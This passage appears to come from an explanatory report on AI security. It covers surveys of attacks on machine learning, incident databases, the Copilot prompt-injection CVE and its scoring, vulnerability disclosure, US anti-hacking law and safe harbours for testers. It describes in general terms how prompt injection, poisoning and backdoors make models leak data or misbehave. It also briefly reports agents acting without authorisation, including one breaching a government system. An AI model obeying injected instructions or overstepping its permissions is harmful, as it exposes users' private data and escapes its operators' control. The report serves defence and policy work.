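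Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, which does not match its findings. Asked which attack would affect them most, ten organisations chose poisoning, six chose model stealing and only two chose adversarial examples, although much of the research concerned them. The counts for all the attacks add up to 29, more than the 28 organisations interviewed, so at least one count is wrong.

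The interviews are now mainly of historical interest. They left out start-ups, gave a lot of weight to security-sensitive industries, and took place before language models were widely used. They also measured how prepared organisations were, not how often they were attacked. Siva Kumar later helped organise the 2022 workshop, so the interviews and the workshop should not count as entirely independent evidence.

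*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) asked about attacks directly. Of 139 practitioners, 24 (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented their AI systems, but only five described what were clearly attacks on machine learning:

- Three described evasion. Two of these concerned image recognition in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors deliberately.
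- Two described poisoning. In one case, workers who labelled training data feared that automation would replace them, and they stalled or sabotaged the work.

Of the other 19 answers, six described data breaches, four described ordinary attacks such as resource theft, and nine were too vague to classify. The share of respondents who knew of an attack on a model was about 2% excluding the two doubtful cases and about 10% including all nine vague answers. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for industry as a whole, because the researchers found participants through personal contacts and online communities, and respondents could report only the attacks they had noticed.

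The same group then studied how many systems an outsider could attack at all. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), they surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023. Only 4.1% gave outsiders the access that white-box evasion requires, but 34.6% gave enough for black-box evasion. The researchers also compared the number of queries that outsiders could make with the number that published attacks needed:

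| Number of queries | Systems that allow it | Black-box evasion papers that need it | Model-stealing papers that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |

The remaining 19.1% did not answer. Research concentrated on the middle of the range, while most systems allowed no queries, only a few or an unlimited number. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would have been possible against about 24% of the systems, including those that allow more queries. Grosse and colleagues concluded that research is often "too generous with the attacker", although they found that all six kinds of attack they studied were possible against some systems.

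The survey also criticised research on poisoning because the attacker in 13 of 16 papers altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and few companies drew that share of their data from public sources. This criticism now applies much less to language models, because Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor by poisoning only a tiny share of the training data. Almost half of the practitioners (48.1%) also adapted models from other organisations, so an attacker could have reached them through a supplier without altering their own data.

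The figures on access may not describe current systems well. The researchers did not survey people who said they worked only with products such as ChatGPT, and many companies now use AI mainly through such products. Unlike an internal model for forecasting sales, a public chatbot or an e-mail assistant has to accept text from outsiders.

More recent work suggests the mismatch between research and practice has continued. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that most research on attacks still concerns evasion, while practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft. It also cites an earlier study in which 24% of practitioners had not heard of any of the common attacks they were asked about. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) uses new interviews with industry professionals to examine whether their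 concern depends on their background. In the 2022 survey, people who knew more about attacks on machine learning were more concerned about them. This may be because they recognise dangers that others miss or because they overrate the ones they have studied.

### Incident records and threat reports

Musser and colleagues found very few confirmed attacks in public records when they checked in September 2022. Of the 15 case studies in MITRE's ATLAS, only one resembled a standard type of malicious attack outside the laboratory, the poisoning of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned offensive language from its users. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, had four incidents marked as deliberate or expected, and only one of these was clearly an attack of a kind that researchers study. Musser and colleagues knew of only one entry in the US National Vulnerability Database for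 a flaw in a machine-learning model.

The number of case studies in MITRE's ATLAS had almost quadrupled to 57 by May 2026. MITRE had meanwhile made reporting faster and worked with companies to find more cases, so the increase does not show that attacks rose by as much. Some of the added cases are also demonstrations by researchers.

The total number of attacks on AI depends heavily on what counts as one. Attacks were already common in 2020 if wearing a mask to fool an identity-checking service counts as evasion, but there may have been almost none if only methods from research papers count.

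Government threat reports cover far more incidents but do not usually count attacks on models separately. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, analysed 8,257 incidents from 2025 for its *Threat Landscape 2026*. According to Help Net Security's *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (2026), 51.3% were denial-of-service attacks, which typically flood a website with traffic until it stops working, and 39.5% involved unauthorised access. These categories describe what happened to the victim, so a theft of files through prompt injection might appear under unauthorised access with no sign that a model was involved.

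ENISA's discussion of AI is mostly about attacks that use it. Professional Security's *EU Threat Landscape* reports that during 2025 the agency saw criminals and state-linked groups adopt AI, though "often in a supporting role". ENISA also says that attackers increasingly target AI itself, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Peste 57% din atacurile cibernetice din 2025 asupra entităților din UE*, a Romanian news report. The previous year's edition of ENISA's threat report called AI "a new point of exposure" and noted a rise in attacks on the AI supply chain, according to the agency's *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups*.

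Attackers' use of AI tools may also increase the danger to AI systems. ENISA (2026) warned in July that the most advanced models shorten the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation. That matters for an e-mail assistant because it relies on a lot of ordinary software. According to a Cisco report summarised by Morris in *Security in 2026*, attackers often target the components around a model rather than the model itself. Cisco has an interest in this finding because it sells security products, but most of the cases in ATLAS's OpenClaw report also depended on the agent's tools and settings.

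Counting incidents is a poor way to measure harm. In ENISA's data, ideology motivated 57.3% of incidents, but these generally caused little damage. Financially motivated incidents made up only 29.2%, yet ENISA considers them the most serious short-term threat to organisations. Similarly, a thousand jailbreaks that produce rude jokes would matter less than one theft of a company's correspondence.

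### Do real attackers use the methods that researchers study?

Many researchers create adversarial examples using gradients, which measure how a model's output changes with small changes to its input. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a group from universities and industry argued that actual attackers use simpler tactics, and that security staff have therefore given low priority to defences against gradient-based attacks.

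Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident that came from adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They then obtained data from a company's working detector of fraudulent web pages. Most of the pages that the detector classified with low confidence differed from anything in its training data. In a small number of the others, the researchers found decades-old techniques that still worked. Vassilev and colleagues took their example of simple image edits from this study.

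The main argument is economic. An attacker will choose the method with the lowest cost per success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. Suppose a crude alteration to a fraudulent page costs £10 and works 5% of the time, while a carefully calculated one costs £500 and works 50% of the time. The crude method costs £200 per success and the calculated one £1,000, so the crude method is the better choice unless the attacker has only one chance or the prize is very large.

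Research papers usually measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries, which leaves out the attacker's time and skill. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit. The third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal in a hurry might prefer the third-placed team's method.

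Real systems also contain more than one model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, which combines learned models with other techniques in several layers. The early layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and the system does not respond immediately. This makes it harder for a spammer to find out which change worked than it would be for a researcher with direct access to one classifier. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 88 concerned adversarial machine learning, and 78 of those considered only deep learning. Only three gave a cost in money.

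Later work has supported parts of this argument. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, mostly from ATLAS, and argued that many posed limited practical risk. In some, academics had attacked working products without malice, and it was unclear who else would have a motive to do so. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. Such detectors do not normally answer outsiders' queries, and any traffic an attacker alters must still work.

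At the end of their conference presentation, Apruzzese and colleagues asked again whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)." A successful attack of this kind may leave no evidence of how the attacker found it.

### The case that low counts are misleading

Musser and colleagues accept that much research uses unrealistic scenarios, such as attackers who can change individual pixels in a system's input. CSET's *Summary of Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* urges researchers and security practitioners to develop more realistic threat models together. But Musser and colleagues think ATLAS probably represents "a severe undercount" of attacks on deep learning systems, and they do not infer from the low counts of recorded attacks that attacks are rare.

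Policy researchers doubt the records of attacks on AI systems for several reasons. Most information about AI vulnerabilities comes from researchers, security companies and organisations' own tests. Nobody keeps a standard inventory of models, datasets and their flaws, so nobody knows how many vulnerable systems are in use. Recognising an attack may also take knowledge of machine learning that many security teams lack. Companies that discover an attack have reason to keep quiet because AI flaws attract publicity, and some may prefer not to look for flaws.

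A simple calculation shows how much these gaps could matter:

public cases = attacks × share noticed × share recognised as attacks on AI × share disclosed

Poor detection is a good reason to distrust a low count of attacks, but it cannot show that the true number is high. In a hypothetical case where victims notice 20% of attacks, recognise half of those as attacks on AI and disclose 10% of the ones they recognise, only 1% become public, so ten public cases would imply 1,000 attacks. If the shares were instead 80%, 90% and 50%, the same ten cases would imply only about 28. Nobody has measured the real percentages well enough to choose between such estimates.

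Language models and agents are a stronger reason for concern, because attacking them can take little effort. An attacker can write a prompt injection in ordinary language without calculating anything. Musser and colleagues noticed the change just before they published their report. Soon after ChatGPT's release, its users were working together on ways to make it ignore its safety rules, using methods unlike the sophisticated ones in research papers. Real attackers still did not need gradients, but that no longer meant attacking a model was difficult or expensive.

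Agents also increase what a successful attacker can gain. Taking control of an agent may give access to a mailbox, a payment tool or a company's code, whereas fooling an image classifier produces a wrong label, which may be worth little. The workshop's participants expected attacks to be most common where they offered criminals a clear profit or gave a state a strategic advantage, and agents with such access fit that description.

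Aikido goes further than the International AI Safety Report by arguing that companies should assume any agent that handles untrusted content is vulnerable. Aikido sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, but David C reached a similar conclusion. The assumption is a good reason to limit an agent's permissions, which is cheap and doesn't require knowing how often attacks occur. It gives less support for an expensive monitoring programme, because the value of monitoring depends on the number of attacks.

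Recent cases of agents acting without authorisation show that agents can do damage outside the laboratory, but they do not settle the dispute. NIST's category of control incidents excludes actions that an attacker directed, so these cases are better evidence of what an agent could do under an attacker's control than of how many people are trying to take control of one.

The evidence supports Apruzzese and colleagues on gradient-based evasion, since years of searching have produced no confirmed criminal case. That conclusion should not extend to attacks on AI in general. Fraudsters have long used simple methods to fool identity checks and phishing detectors, and prompt injection requires no more expertise. The two sides also differ less in their practical recommendations than in their estimates of the threat. Apruzzese and colleagues want defenders to consider the whole system and the attacker's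 costs, and they see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Even with better estimates, a company would still have to decide how much risk to accept. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, helps organisations identify, measure and manage risks, but it does not prescribe their risk tolerance, which is how much risk they are prepared to bear to achieve their objectives. According to the framework, the acceptable level depends heavily on a system's context and use, varies with an organisation's priorities and resources, and changes over time as technology, policies and norms develop.

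A single limit on the attack success rate would not work even for the bank and the e-mail assistant, because a rate that the bank can tolerate may be too high for the assistant. A limit strict enough for the assistant would force the bank to refuse many honest customers. Any limit would also depend on the test used to measure the success rate.

NIST is not a regulator, and its framework is voluntary. The framework calls on organisations to follow any risk limits set by law, regulators or their industry, and to define a reasonable tolerance where there are none. Its one general limit is that if a system is causing severe harm or poses a catastrophic risk, its developers and operators should safely stop work on it until they can manage the risk.

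In most cases, then, the organisation that builds or uses a system decides. Musser and colleagues likewise let organisations choose between withdrawing a vulnerable system and keeping it in service with mitigations. They say an organisation should first ask what other controls are available, how much a defence would reduce performance, and which choice would be best for the system's users and the people it affects. They also suggest finding ways to involve those people while the system is still in development.

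Several organisations may share the decision to deploy an AI assistant without agreeing on it. The developer of a language model decides when it is safe enough to release, a software company decides which tools to connect to it, and an employer decides which mailboxes the assistant may read. Each may assume that another has dealt with the main danger. Microsoft's interviewers found this assumption in 2020, when some security analysts expected popular machine-learning software to be secure already, and one organisation expected its AI provider to supply robust models.

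The losses from a risk may also fall on people outside the organisation that accepts it. Suppose a company gains £500,000 a year by letting its assistant send e-mail without approval, and expects attacks to cost the company £100,000 a year and the people it writes to £1 million. The company expects to be £400,000 a year better off, but the decision causes a net loss of £600,000 when everyone's losses are counted. The recipients have had no say in the decision and may not know that an assistant wrote the e-mails.

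Most of the workshop's participants therefore thought that people should generally know when a high-risk AI system is used on them, for instance in a decision about credit, housing or a job. Many also wanted developers to disclose important trade-offs, such as accepting weaker security for better performance, so that people could challenge harmful decisions. Participants disagreed about how much developers should disclose, and many opposed publishing every known vulnerability.

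## Reporting flaws and the law on testing

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it and publishes the details later, normally once a fix is ready. Security researchers and software companies developed the practice over about thirty years. It works less well for AI because it relies on numbered product versions, faults that engineers can reproduce, and patches. It is also often unclear how much testing the law allows researchers to do to find flaws.

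### From private report to publication

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in version 4.2 of a document reader. She reports it to the vendor, whose engineers reproduce it. The vendor obtains an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability its own number so that everyone knows which flaw is meant. An analyst rates the flaw's severity from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The vendor then releases version 4.3 and publishes an advisory, and customers install the new version.

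Microsoft followed these steps in 2025 for a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software. Anyone able to e-mail a user could have exploited the flaw to obtain private information that the assistant had access to. Aim Security, a start-up, discovered the flaw in January 2025, and it received the identifier CVE-2025-32711.

Aim knew whom to tell about the flaw because Microsoft made the product and has a team that receives such reports. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Microsoft still took five months to deal with it. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, considered that very long for such a flaw. He attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, since it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

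Engineers also need more information to reproduce a fault in a model. The document reader fails in the same way whenever it opens the same file, but a model may follow a malicious instruction on one attempt and ignore it on the next. A useful report therefore gives the number of both attempts and successes. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents in *FLARE-AI* and consulted developers about what they need. The developers wanted to know the model and its version, where the reporter was, and whether the reporter had used a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most of the forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

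Microsoft could assign the CVE number itself because the programme authorises it to do so for its own products. It reserved the number on 9 April 2025 and published the entry on 11 June, according to the copy of the record in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database. The record has only a dash in place of the usual list of affected versions. A tag marks Copilot as an "exclusively hosted service", meaning that it runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers have no copy whose version they could check.

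CVE numbers suit flaws in particular products better than weaknesses that many models share. One early entry for machine learning, CVE-2019-20634, concerns a single company's e-mail filter. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) describes a broader warning from the CERT Coordination Center, a US body that helps researchers and vendors to coordinate disclosure. The center warned in a vulnerability note that most learned classifiers are open to manipulation, a problem that no single vendor could resolve by releasing a new version. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) collects AI flaws separately, but *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that it focuses on the development phase and lists only 40 vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023.

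### Scoring the Copilot flaw

Severity scores involve judgement even in ordinary software. Microsoft gave the Copilot flaw 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5, which counts as high. CVSS 3.1, the version both used, combines a number for how easy the attack is with a number for its impact. Both organisations put ease at 3.9, the highest possible value, because an attacker needed no account and no action by the user. NVD counted a high loss of confidentiality and no other harm, which made the impact 3.6:

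3.6 + 3.9 = 7.5

Microsoft added a small loss of integrity. It also judged that an attack could do harm beyond the component that contained the flaw, which CVSS calls a change of scope. The impact rose to 4.7, and the formula for a changed scope multiplies the total by 1.08:

1.08 × (4.7 + 3.9) ≈ 9.3

The decision about scope accounts for 1.1 of the 1.8 points between the scores, and the loss of integrity for the other 0.7. Scope is hard to judge for an assistant designed to work across mailboxes, files and chats. The actual severity also varies between customers, because an assistant that can read only one folder can leak much less than one that can read everything its user can. The CVSS base score also doesn't include how often an attack succeeds. If an injection works once in fifty attempts, an analyst can rate its complexity as low because each attempt takes little effort, or high because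 most attempts fail.

The flaw was also hard to categorise. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists it as command injection. The record now has a broader category, for software that fails to neutralise "special elements" in text before passing it on. In an SQL injection, those elements are characters such as quotation marks. But a malicious instruction to a language model can consist entirely of ordinary words, so an engineer following the category's advice would find no special elements to neutralise.

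### What a patch and an advisory achieve

Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April but found related security problems in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* also dates the final patch to May. Customers had nothing to install because Microsoft changed its own servers. This is an advantage over software that customers patch themselves, such as a document reader, because some customers take months to install a patch and attackers can use the advisory to find them. The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot compare the old and new versions to check the repair. They can do so for a model with open weights, but every user has to replace their own copy.

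A patch may also block one route of attack and leave the underlying weakness. Gruss told Goldman that a lasting solution would require redesigning agents to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. David C also attributes prompt injection to the lack of this separation. The CVE entry therefore records that Microsoft dealt with this particular flaw but gives no assurance about similar ones. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* describes a later flaw in the same product, which again requires no action from customers.

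An advisory normally tells customers to act, but heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* points out that the one for Copilot was published only for transparency. Microsoft said that the flaw had not affected any customers, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recorded no exploitation. Some of the systems built around CVE numbers make little sense for such a flaw. In November 2026 the record still carried an automated estimate of a 7% chance of exploitation, a figure meant to help companies decide what to patch first. Microsoft had fixed the flaw more than a year earlier, and nobody else had anything to patch.

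The information was more useful to other vendors. Aim waited to publish until Microsoft had finished fixing the flaw, and hoped that companies with similar products would then look for similar flaws. Aim, which sells protection for AI systems, also gained from the attention. But the delay protected only Copilot's users. If another company's assistant had the same weakness, that company and its attackers learned of it at the same time.

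### Extending the existing process or building another

Participants in the CSET workshop thought CVE, CVSS and coordinated disclosure were probably broad enough to manage many AI vulnerabilities. Musser and colleagues therefore recommended that companies and researchers experiment with extending them. They acknowledged that the differences between AI flaws and ordinary ones would complicate the work, and they warned companies not to assign it to existing security teams without extra training and resources.

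The Copilot case supports this view, since the existing process produced a private report, a fix and a public record. But it was a favourable case, because one company made the product and an outsider could obtain private data, which clearly broke a security policy. Some participants at the workshop thought AI vulnerabilities had more in common with algorithmic bias than with software bugs. If a recruiter's tool consistently marks down applicants from one region, no attacker is involved, and a security team may decide that it isn't responsible for the problem.

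In 2025, Longpre and others proposed a broader system for outsiders to report flaws in general-purpose AI. *FLARE-AI*, which draws on that proposal, defines flaws to include conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The policy may be unwritten, and the flaw need not have caused harm or involve an attacker. Longpre and colleagues also distinguish a flaw from an incident, which is an event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation.

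The survey by Longpre and colleagues shows that present arrangements make it hard to report a flaw that affects several developers' models. Reporting forms range from 7 fields, on one of OpenAI's two forms, to 53, on the form for MITRE's ATLAS. The forms use different categories of harm, and the organisations that receive reports do not normally pass them on to everyone affected. A researcher reporting the same flaw to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and CERT would have to fill in at least 30 required fields across four forms. Many AI researchers did not know that these channels existed. Some post jailbreaks on social media instead, occasionally in ways that Longpre and colleagues consider irresponsible.

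The FLARE-AI tool has six required fields and can send one report to many recipients. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it with bad intent, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Their answers determine the later questions. If the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the tool directs the reporter to the proper authorities and does not accept the report, because possessing or submitting the evidence may itself be a crime. Only one of the 12 surveyed systems gave any guidance on this. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes distributing reports by subscription. A developer could subscribe to reports tagged with the name of its model, and a government agency to those tagged with an impact on cybersecurity.

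With faster distribution, researchers still have to decide when to publish. Suppose a flaw affects five developers, and each has an independent 80% chance of fixing it within 90 days, a common deadline in ordinary disclosure. The chance that all five meet the deadline is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Otherwise, the researcher has to choose between publishing, which exposes the slowest developer's customers, and waiting, which keeps everyone else's customers uninformed.

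A system that accepts every kind of flaw needs people to read the reports and decide which ones matter. Longpre and colleagues concede that people will disagree on these decisions, which require judgements about acceptable AI behaviour, and that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. Their tool reduces the risk from attackers by storing no reports by default. They tested early versions with researchers who reported real flaws, but have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. Several of them work for organisations that receive such reports, including Google and CERT, which gives them relevant experience and an interest in the tool's success.

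The two proposals conflict less than they first appear to, because FLARE-AI produces reports that fit the CVE system and CERT's procedures. A researcher could report a flaw like Copilot's through the new form, and the report could then follow the existing process. The better argument for a broad reporting system is that the existing process has no obvious place for harmful behaviour that breaches no security policy, and extending CVE numbers to such behaviour would not create a team responsible for fixing it. A researcher who finds an ordinary security flaw in one company's product loses little by using the existing process.

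### Sharing incidents

A company that suffers an attack could warn others, but Musser and colleagues reported in 2023 that there were few trusted ways to do so. Several participants in the CSET workshop, from industry and government, said they would benefit from regular exchanges. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database mostly contain failures or misuse, and because they depend on public reports, a company cannot use them to describe an attack confidentially.

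In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, to be led by the Department of Homeland Security. Banking and several other industries already have such centres, where members exchange warnings about attacks. The government's progress on the AI centre is unclear, and accounts of NIST's latest plans by MeriTalk and ExecutiveGov do not describe a working one. According to both, NIST will set up a "community of interest" on incident management to exchange lessons, and will examine whether its existing guide to sharing threat information needs changes for AI.

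Those plans come from NIST Internal Report 8621, which summarises the workshop of May 2026 and followed from another recommendation in the Action Plan. Its findings help to explain why companies would struggle to share incidents even if they had somewhere to do so:

- Ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and user accounts may not detect a prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour.
- A model may respond differently when investigators repeat the same conditions, so they may be unable to reproduce an incident.
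- Isolating one computer may not stop an agent that has access to several connected services. Responders may also have to withdraw its credentials and permissions.
- The company that suffers an incident may not hold the evidence. Model providers, cloud companies and resellers may control the technical records and the means of repair.

Suppose an attacker uses a hidden instruction to make a company's e-mail assistant leak a price list. The mail system's log records an authorised program sending an ordinary message. Investigators need the assistant's inputs and tool calls to find out why it was sent, and the supplier may hold those records. Participants in the NIST workshop therefore wanted contracts to include audit rights, commitments to preserve evidence and duties to notify customers of incidents. They also recognised that the same records may contain private correspondence, so a company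 may be least able to share the evidence that would help others.

Participants also asked for common reporting formats and consistent terms. According to NIST's workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, the planned work on misuse and malfunction focuses on harm, particularly to national security and public safety. MeriTalk notes that the road map sets no deadlines.

A company also has to decide which category an event belongs to. Because NIST, NSA and CISA count actions caused by prompt injection or a backdoor as instructed, an attack through the Copilot flaw would have been a cybersecurity incident and not primarily a "control incident". The agencies also define a "near-miss" as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A flaw that a researcher reports before anyone exploits it may be neither a control incident nor a near-miss.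 A count of control incidents alone would therefore leave out most of what this field studies.

Slow notification can make shared information much less useful. The co-founder of Mitiga, writing for TechRadar, says that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after an OpenAI agent breached a government system. When sharing is voluntary, each company also chooses what it reveals. A bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in September 2026 would create a five-member board, with no regulatory powers, to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI, according to ExecutiveGov.

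### Anti-hacking law and attacks that need no break-in

Researchers who probe working systems for flaws may look like attackers, and in the United States the same law may apply to them. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) began as a narrow statute in 1984, and Congress has since widened it. Siva Kumar and colleagues examined two of its offences. One is obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". The other is knowingly sending a program, information, code or command that intentionally damages a computer without authorization. Courts have applied the law to practically any computer connected to the internet, and people who suffer losses can also sue.

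The offence of unauthorised access covers a thief who logs in with a stolen password, but it fits attacks on models badly because the attacker is often allowed to use the system. Someone who extracts a model through its public interface may be a paying customer, and a stranger who attacks an e-mail assistant by sending it a message is using the address as intended.

When Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote, federal appeals courts disagreed about what "exceeds authorized access" meant. Courts covering states such as Illinois and Texas used a broad reading, under which people broke the law if they used permitted access for an improper purpose, for instance by breaching the terms of service. Courts covering New York and California used a narrow reading, under which people broke the law only if they got past a technical barrier to information closed to them. Siva Kumar and colleagues applied both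 readings to a paying user of an online image-recognition service. They assumed terms based on Google's, which forbade reverse engineering, disrupting the service and building databases from its results.

| Attack | Access offence, narrow reading | Access offence, broad reading | Damage offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | No | No | No |
| Recovering private features of the training data | No | Possible | No |
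| Membership inference | No | Possible | No |
| Model extraction | No | Possible | No |
| Making a model do a different task | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning | No | Possible | Yes |
| Tampering with a model in the supply chain | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Exploiting flaws in the underlying software | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On the narrow reading, the access offence covers only the last two attacks, both of which can involve an ordinary break-in. The damage offence covers some of the others, because the law defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. NIST's taxonomy uses "integrity" differently, classing evasion as an attack on integrity because it produces a wrong answer. Siva Kumar and colleagues thought evasion caused no legal damage, since the model itself is unchanged.

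Their reasoning is less convincing for the fifth attack, in which someone sends special queries to make a model do work its owner did not intend, such as counting squares instead of naming objects. They treated this as impairing the system's integrity, but the queries leave the model unchanged, as in evasion, and a court might well treat the two attacks alike.

The same reasoning gives no clear answer for prompt injection, which became prominent later. A stranger who tricks an assistant into sending out private files has obtained information that was closed to him, which looks like the access offence. His lawyer could reply that he only sent an email, and that the assistant, which had permission to read the files, sent them. The damage offence fits poorly if the files remain intact and the assistant still works.

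### What *Van Buren* settled

Siva Kumar and colleagues predicted that the Supreme Court would adopt the narrow reading and argued that this would improve security, because companies that could not rely on their terms of service would have to build technical protections. The terms deter careful researchers but rarely criminals, who don't read them or ignore them. Companies that suffered losses could still sue under state law, for instance for breach of contract.

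Gruss said that his team spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot, and Microsoft later thanked Aim for reporting the flaw responsibly. The same work on a service with the terms described in the 2020 analysis would breach those terms, and under the broad reading it might also be a crime.

*Van Buren v. United States* concerned a police officer who had access to a police database and looked up information in return for money. In June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access. The Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. A person who obtains information they are entitled to see does not exceed authorised access, even if they do so for a bad reason.

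The ruling removed the main basis for the column of "possible" offences in the table. A customer who sends permitted queries to learn about a model does not break the access provision merely by having an improper purpose. The Court did not decide whether a contract or policy can put information off limits, or whether only technical barriers can. A developer could therefore still argue that its terms closed part of its service to testers. The ruling also did not concern the damage offence, and researchers may face claims under contract or state law.

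A year after the ruling, participants in the CSET workshop still found it unclear whether the law covered some attacks on AI, but they advised against creating a new offence. Musser and colleagues gave two main reasons: malicious attacks are probably already illegal under other laws, and an offence of "AI hacking" would be hard to define without covering innocent conduct.

As an example of the second reason, a law against deliberately causing an AI system to give a wrong result might apply to a person who wears sunglasses to avoid facial recognition, or to an academic who tests a lender's software for bias. With an exception for good intentions, a researcher would still have to prove those intentions after an arrest. A narrower law might apply only to people who use a model to steal data or money, but theft and fraud are already crimes. Letting courts work through the existing law first,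 as advised, leaves researchers uncertain of their legal position in the meantime.

### Safe harbours and company policies

A company can remove much of that uncertainty for its own systems by authorising tests, because it can then hardly claim that the tester's access was unauthorised. It can also offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take action against people who test in good faith and follow stated rules. Musser and colleagues note that many organisations have reduced researchers' legal risks through disclosure programmes that permit or invite outsiders to test their systems.

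AI testers also need protection against losing their accounts. Testing whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests involves making such requests, and the developer's software may close the tester's account in response. In 2024 Longpre and others proposed that developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* also recommends safe harbours, combined with rules of engagement that set out what testers may do. Such rules might require testers to use their own accounts and data, stop as soon as they encounter someone else's, and promptly report what they find.

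Developers have reason to be cautious. A tester and a criminal may type the same words, and a criminal who is caught can claim to be a researcher. A company could approve testers in advance, but it would then be choosing its own critics, and people who discover a flaw by accident would have no protection. Developers also worry about early publication. According to Longpre and colleagues, organisations that receive reports need to know whether the reporter has already published the flaw or is about to, but only the CERT and Google forms include this question.

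A company's promise does not bind prosecutors, other companies or the people whose data a test exposes. A researcher who tests an assistant in someone else's mailbox also needs that person's permission, and no developer can authorise the possession of illegal images. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. That policy did not prevent private lawsuits, and it was written for security flaws, so it may not help someone who tests a model for bias or dangerous advice.

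Company policies likewise deal mainly with security. Longpre and colleagues compared the reporting channels of three large developers:

| Channel | What it accepts | Anonymous reports | Required fields | Allows public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | Yes | 5 | Yes |
| Google's AI reward programme | Vulnerabilities | No | 8–9 | Yes |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | No | 4 | Yes |
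| OpenAI's form for reporting content | Safety incidents | No | 6–9 | No |

Each channel accepts reports only about the company's own systems. Google defines four kinds of attack through prompts but accepts reports of only three in its reward programme, and it sends reports of forbidden content elsewhere. A flaw in OpenAI's systems may fit more than one channel. According to the survey, the three vulnerability programmes have some form of coordination with other organisations, but there is little evidence that developers publish reports or pass them to competitors whose models may have the same flaw. Developers have a commercial reason not to tell their competitors, so a researcher who reports a shared weakness to one developer still has to tell the others.

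## Standards, regulation and liability

A company that receives a researcher's report can still decide that fixing the flaw costs too much. Governments and standards bodies have tried to influence that decision through voluntary guidance, technical standards and binding law, and courts can make a careless company pay for the damage it causes. These approaches differ in whom they apply to, what they require, who checks compliance and the consequences of not complying.

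### NIST's Cyber AI Profile

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary list of 106 outcomes that a security programme should achieve, such as having backups that staff have tested. The draft Cyber AI Profile applies the list to organisations that use AI. Megas and colleagues rate each outcome as a high, moderate or foundational priority, with separate ratings for securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. They call the rating "a subjective exercise" based on observation and expert opinion, and organisations may change the priorities to suit their own risks.

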